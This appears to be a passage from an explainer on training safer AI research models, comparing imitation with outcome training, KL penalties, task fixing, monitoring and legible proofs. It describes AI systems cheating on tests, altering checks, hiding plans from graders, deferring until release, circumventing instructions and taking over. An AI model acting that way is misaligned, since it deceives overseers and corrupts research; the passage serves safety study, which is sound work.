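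Some critics worry that an imitator could contain a hidden planner with its own aims, which would behave well during training and wait for the developers to release it. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the planner could only defer to the part of the model that predicts people. A component that always defers doesn't make the predictions more accurate, so training should replace it with something useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

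A mathematical proof supports a limited version of the safety claim. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that starts with no knowledge of the person it copies and can ask that person to act in its place, though these requests quickly become rare. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit. For example, if a careful researcher would almost never alter a test to make a method look good, there would be a limit on how often the imitator did so. But nobody yet knows how to run this method efficiently enough for practical use, so developers would have to approximate it, and the proof might not apply to the approximation.

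Imitation should also help keep reasoning readable. A model that learns from people's written arguments has a higher loss if it writes in a shorthand people wouldn't use. But people leave out many of their thoughts, and sometimes justify a conclusion with reasons other than the ones that led them to it. A model could imitate the justification well while reaching its answer in a quite different way.

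The imitator would also copy human faults, and running many copies would make rare faults matter. If a researcher would fabricate a result once in 1,000 papers, copies of that researcher would fabricate about ten results in 10,000 papers. The imitator's behaviour in new situations would also be uncertain. No training text records what a person did after gaining total control over humanity, so the model would have to extrapolate, and some people would probably abuse such power. A model running as thousands of copies inside an AI company could be in an unfamiliar position long before it had that much control.

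A predictor may also imitate agents other than people, for example when a prompt leads it to infer that an AI system wrote the text. Cohen and Hutter discuss a model that continues a story about an AI taking over the world. They think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately sets up such a story, and point out that a human author wouldn't know how to take over the world either. Their reply works best for text by human authors. Anthropic's training data for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 included text that other models had generated. A model could learn to cheat by imitation alone if some of its training text came from agents that had learned to cheat for reward.

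Training a model to imitate a careful person is therefore probably safer than training it to maximise a score, but only if the developer knows whose behaviour the model is copying. Relying on imitation would also lose much of what outcome training adds.

### Reducing the risk, and what it costs

Developers can try to combine the two methods by training a model on outcomes while penalising it for moving too far from its base model. A common form of this is

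training goal = expected reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this goal gives each response a probability proportional to

base model's probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the base model cheats on an impossible task once in 1,000 attempts, and only cheating earns a reward of 1. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the trained model cheats 96% of the time. Doubling β to 0.2 reduces this to 13%. But if the base model finds an honest solution to a solvable task once in 1,000 attempts, the stronger penalty would hold that rate to 13% as well, so the developer would lose much of the skill that outcome training was meant to add.

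Even then, the penalty may not prevent rare but serious misbehaviour. A plan that the base model would follow once in a million attempts adds at most 13.8 nats to the divergence, however harmful it is. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this kind of penalty is unreliable when the base model is a predictor. In a new situation, where it is uncertain what a trusted person would do, the predictor has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, and a reward can then make those actions common.

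Developers can avoid this trade-off by fixing the tasks. If they remove impossible tasks and close loopholes in the scoring, training has less cheating to reinforce, and the model can still learn any honest solution. This takes a lot of work, especially for long research tasks, where developers can't foresee every loophole. Leaving those tasks out would make training safer but give the model less practice at research.

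Instructions take very little effort to add, and the results for Opus 4.7 suggest that they can prevent most of the cheating in some settings. But they are not enough by themselves. The ExploitGym agents had clear instructions to use only the intended flaw, and many spent days trying to get round them. Inoculation prompting is also easy to add, but it only limits how far the cheating spreads to other bad behaviour and doesn't remove the cheating itself. A model that has learned to cheat on experiments is still a poor researcher, even if it has no tendency to sabotage anything.

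Other precautions limit what the model can do or learn. MONA stops training from reinforcing plans that cheat over several steps, but it also loses good plans that the overseer can't foresee. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, which the company says takes significant computing power. It also paused many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs until they met stricter security rules, and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. OpenAI's measures slow research down but don't make the model less skilled.

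Hiding the chain of thought from graders is meant to preserve it as evidence. Suppose a model cheats successfully 100 times and writes down its plan in 90 of those cases. If a grader penalises visible plans, training reinforces only the ten cheats without a written plan, and that kind of cheating becomes more common. Baker and colleagues' penalty had this kind of effect. If the reward depends only on the model's actions and final answer, training doesn't directly favour leaving out the plan.

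If developers don't grade the chain of thought, they can't directly reward good reasoning in it, so they lose the more precise feedback that step labels provided in Lightman and colleagues' experiment. They could still grade an argument that the model writes separately. This would protect the chain of thought, but the model might learn to write a persuasive argument that differs from its real reasons.

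Developers can also reward a model for work that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to get the right answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions. They then trained it to write solutions that a smaller model could verify, and people found these easier to check too. But the model's accuracy improved less than when it was trained only on correct answers. For research, the smaller gain may be worth accepting, because a laboratory can't safely act on a better result if nobody can tell whether it is right.
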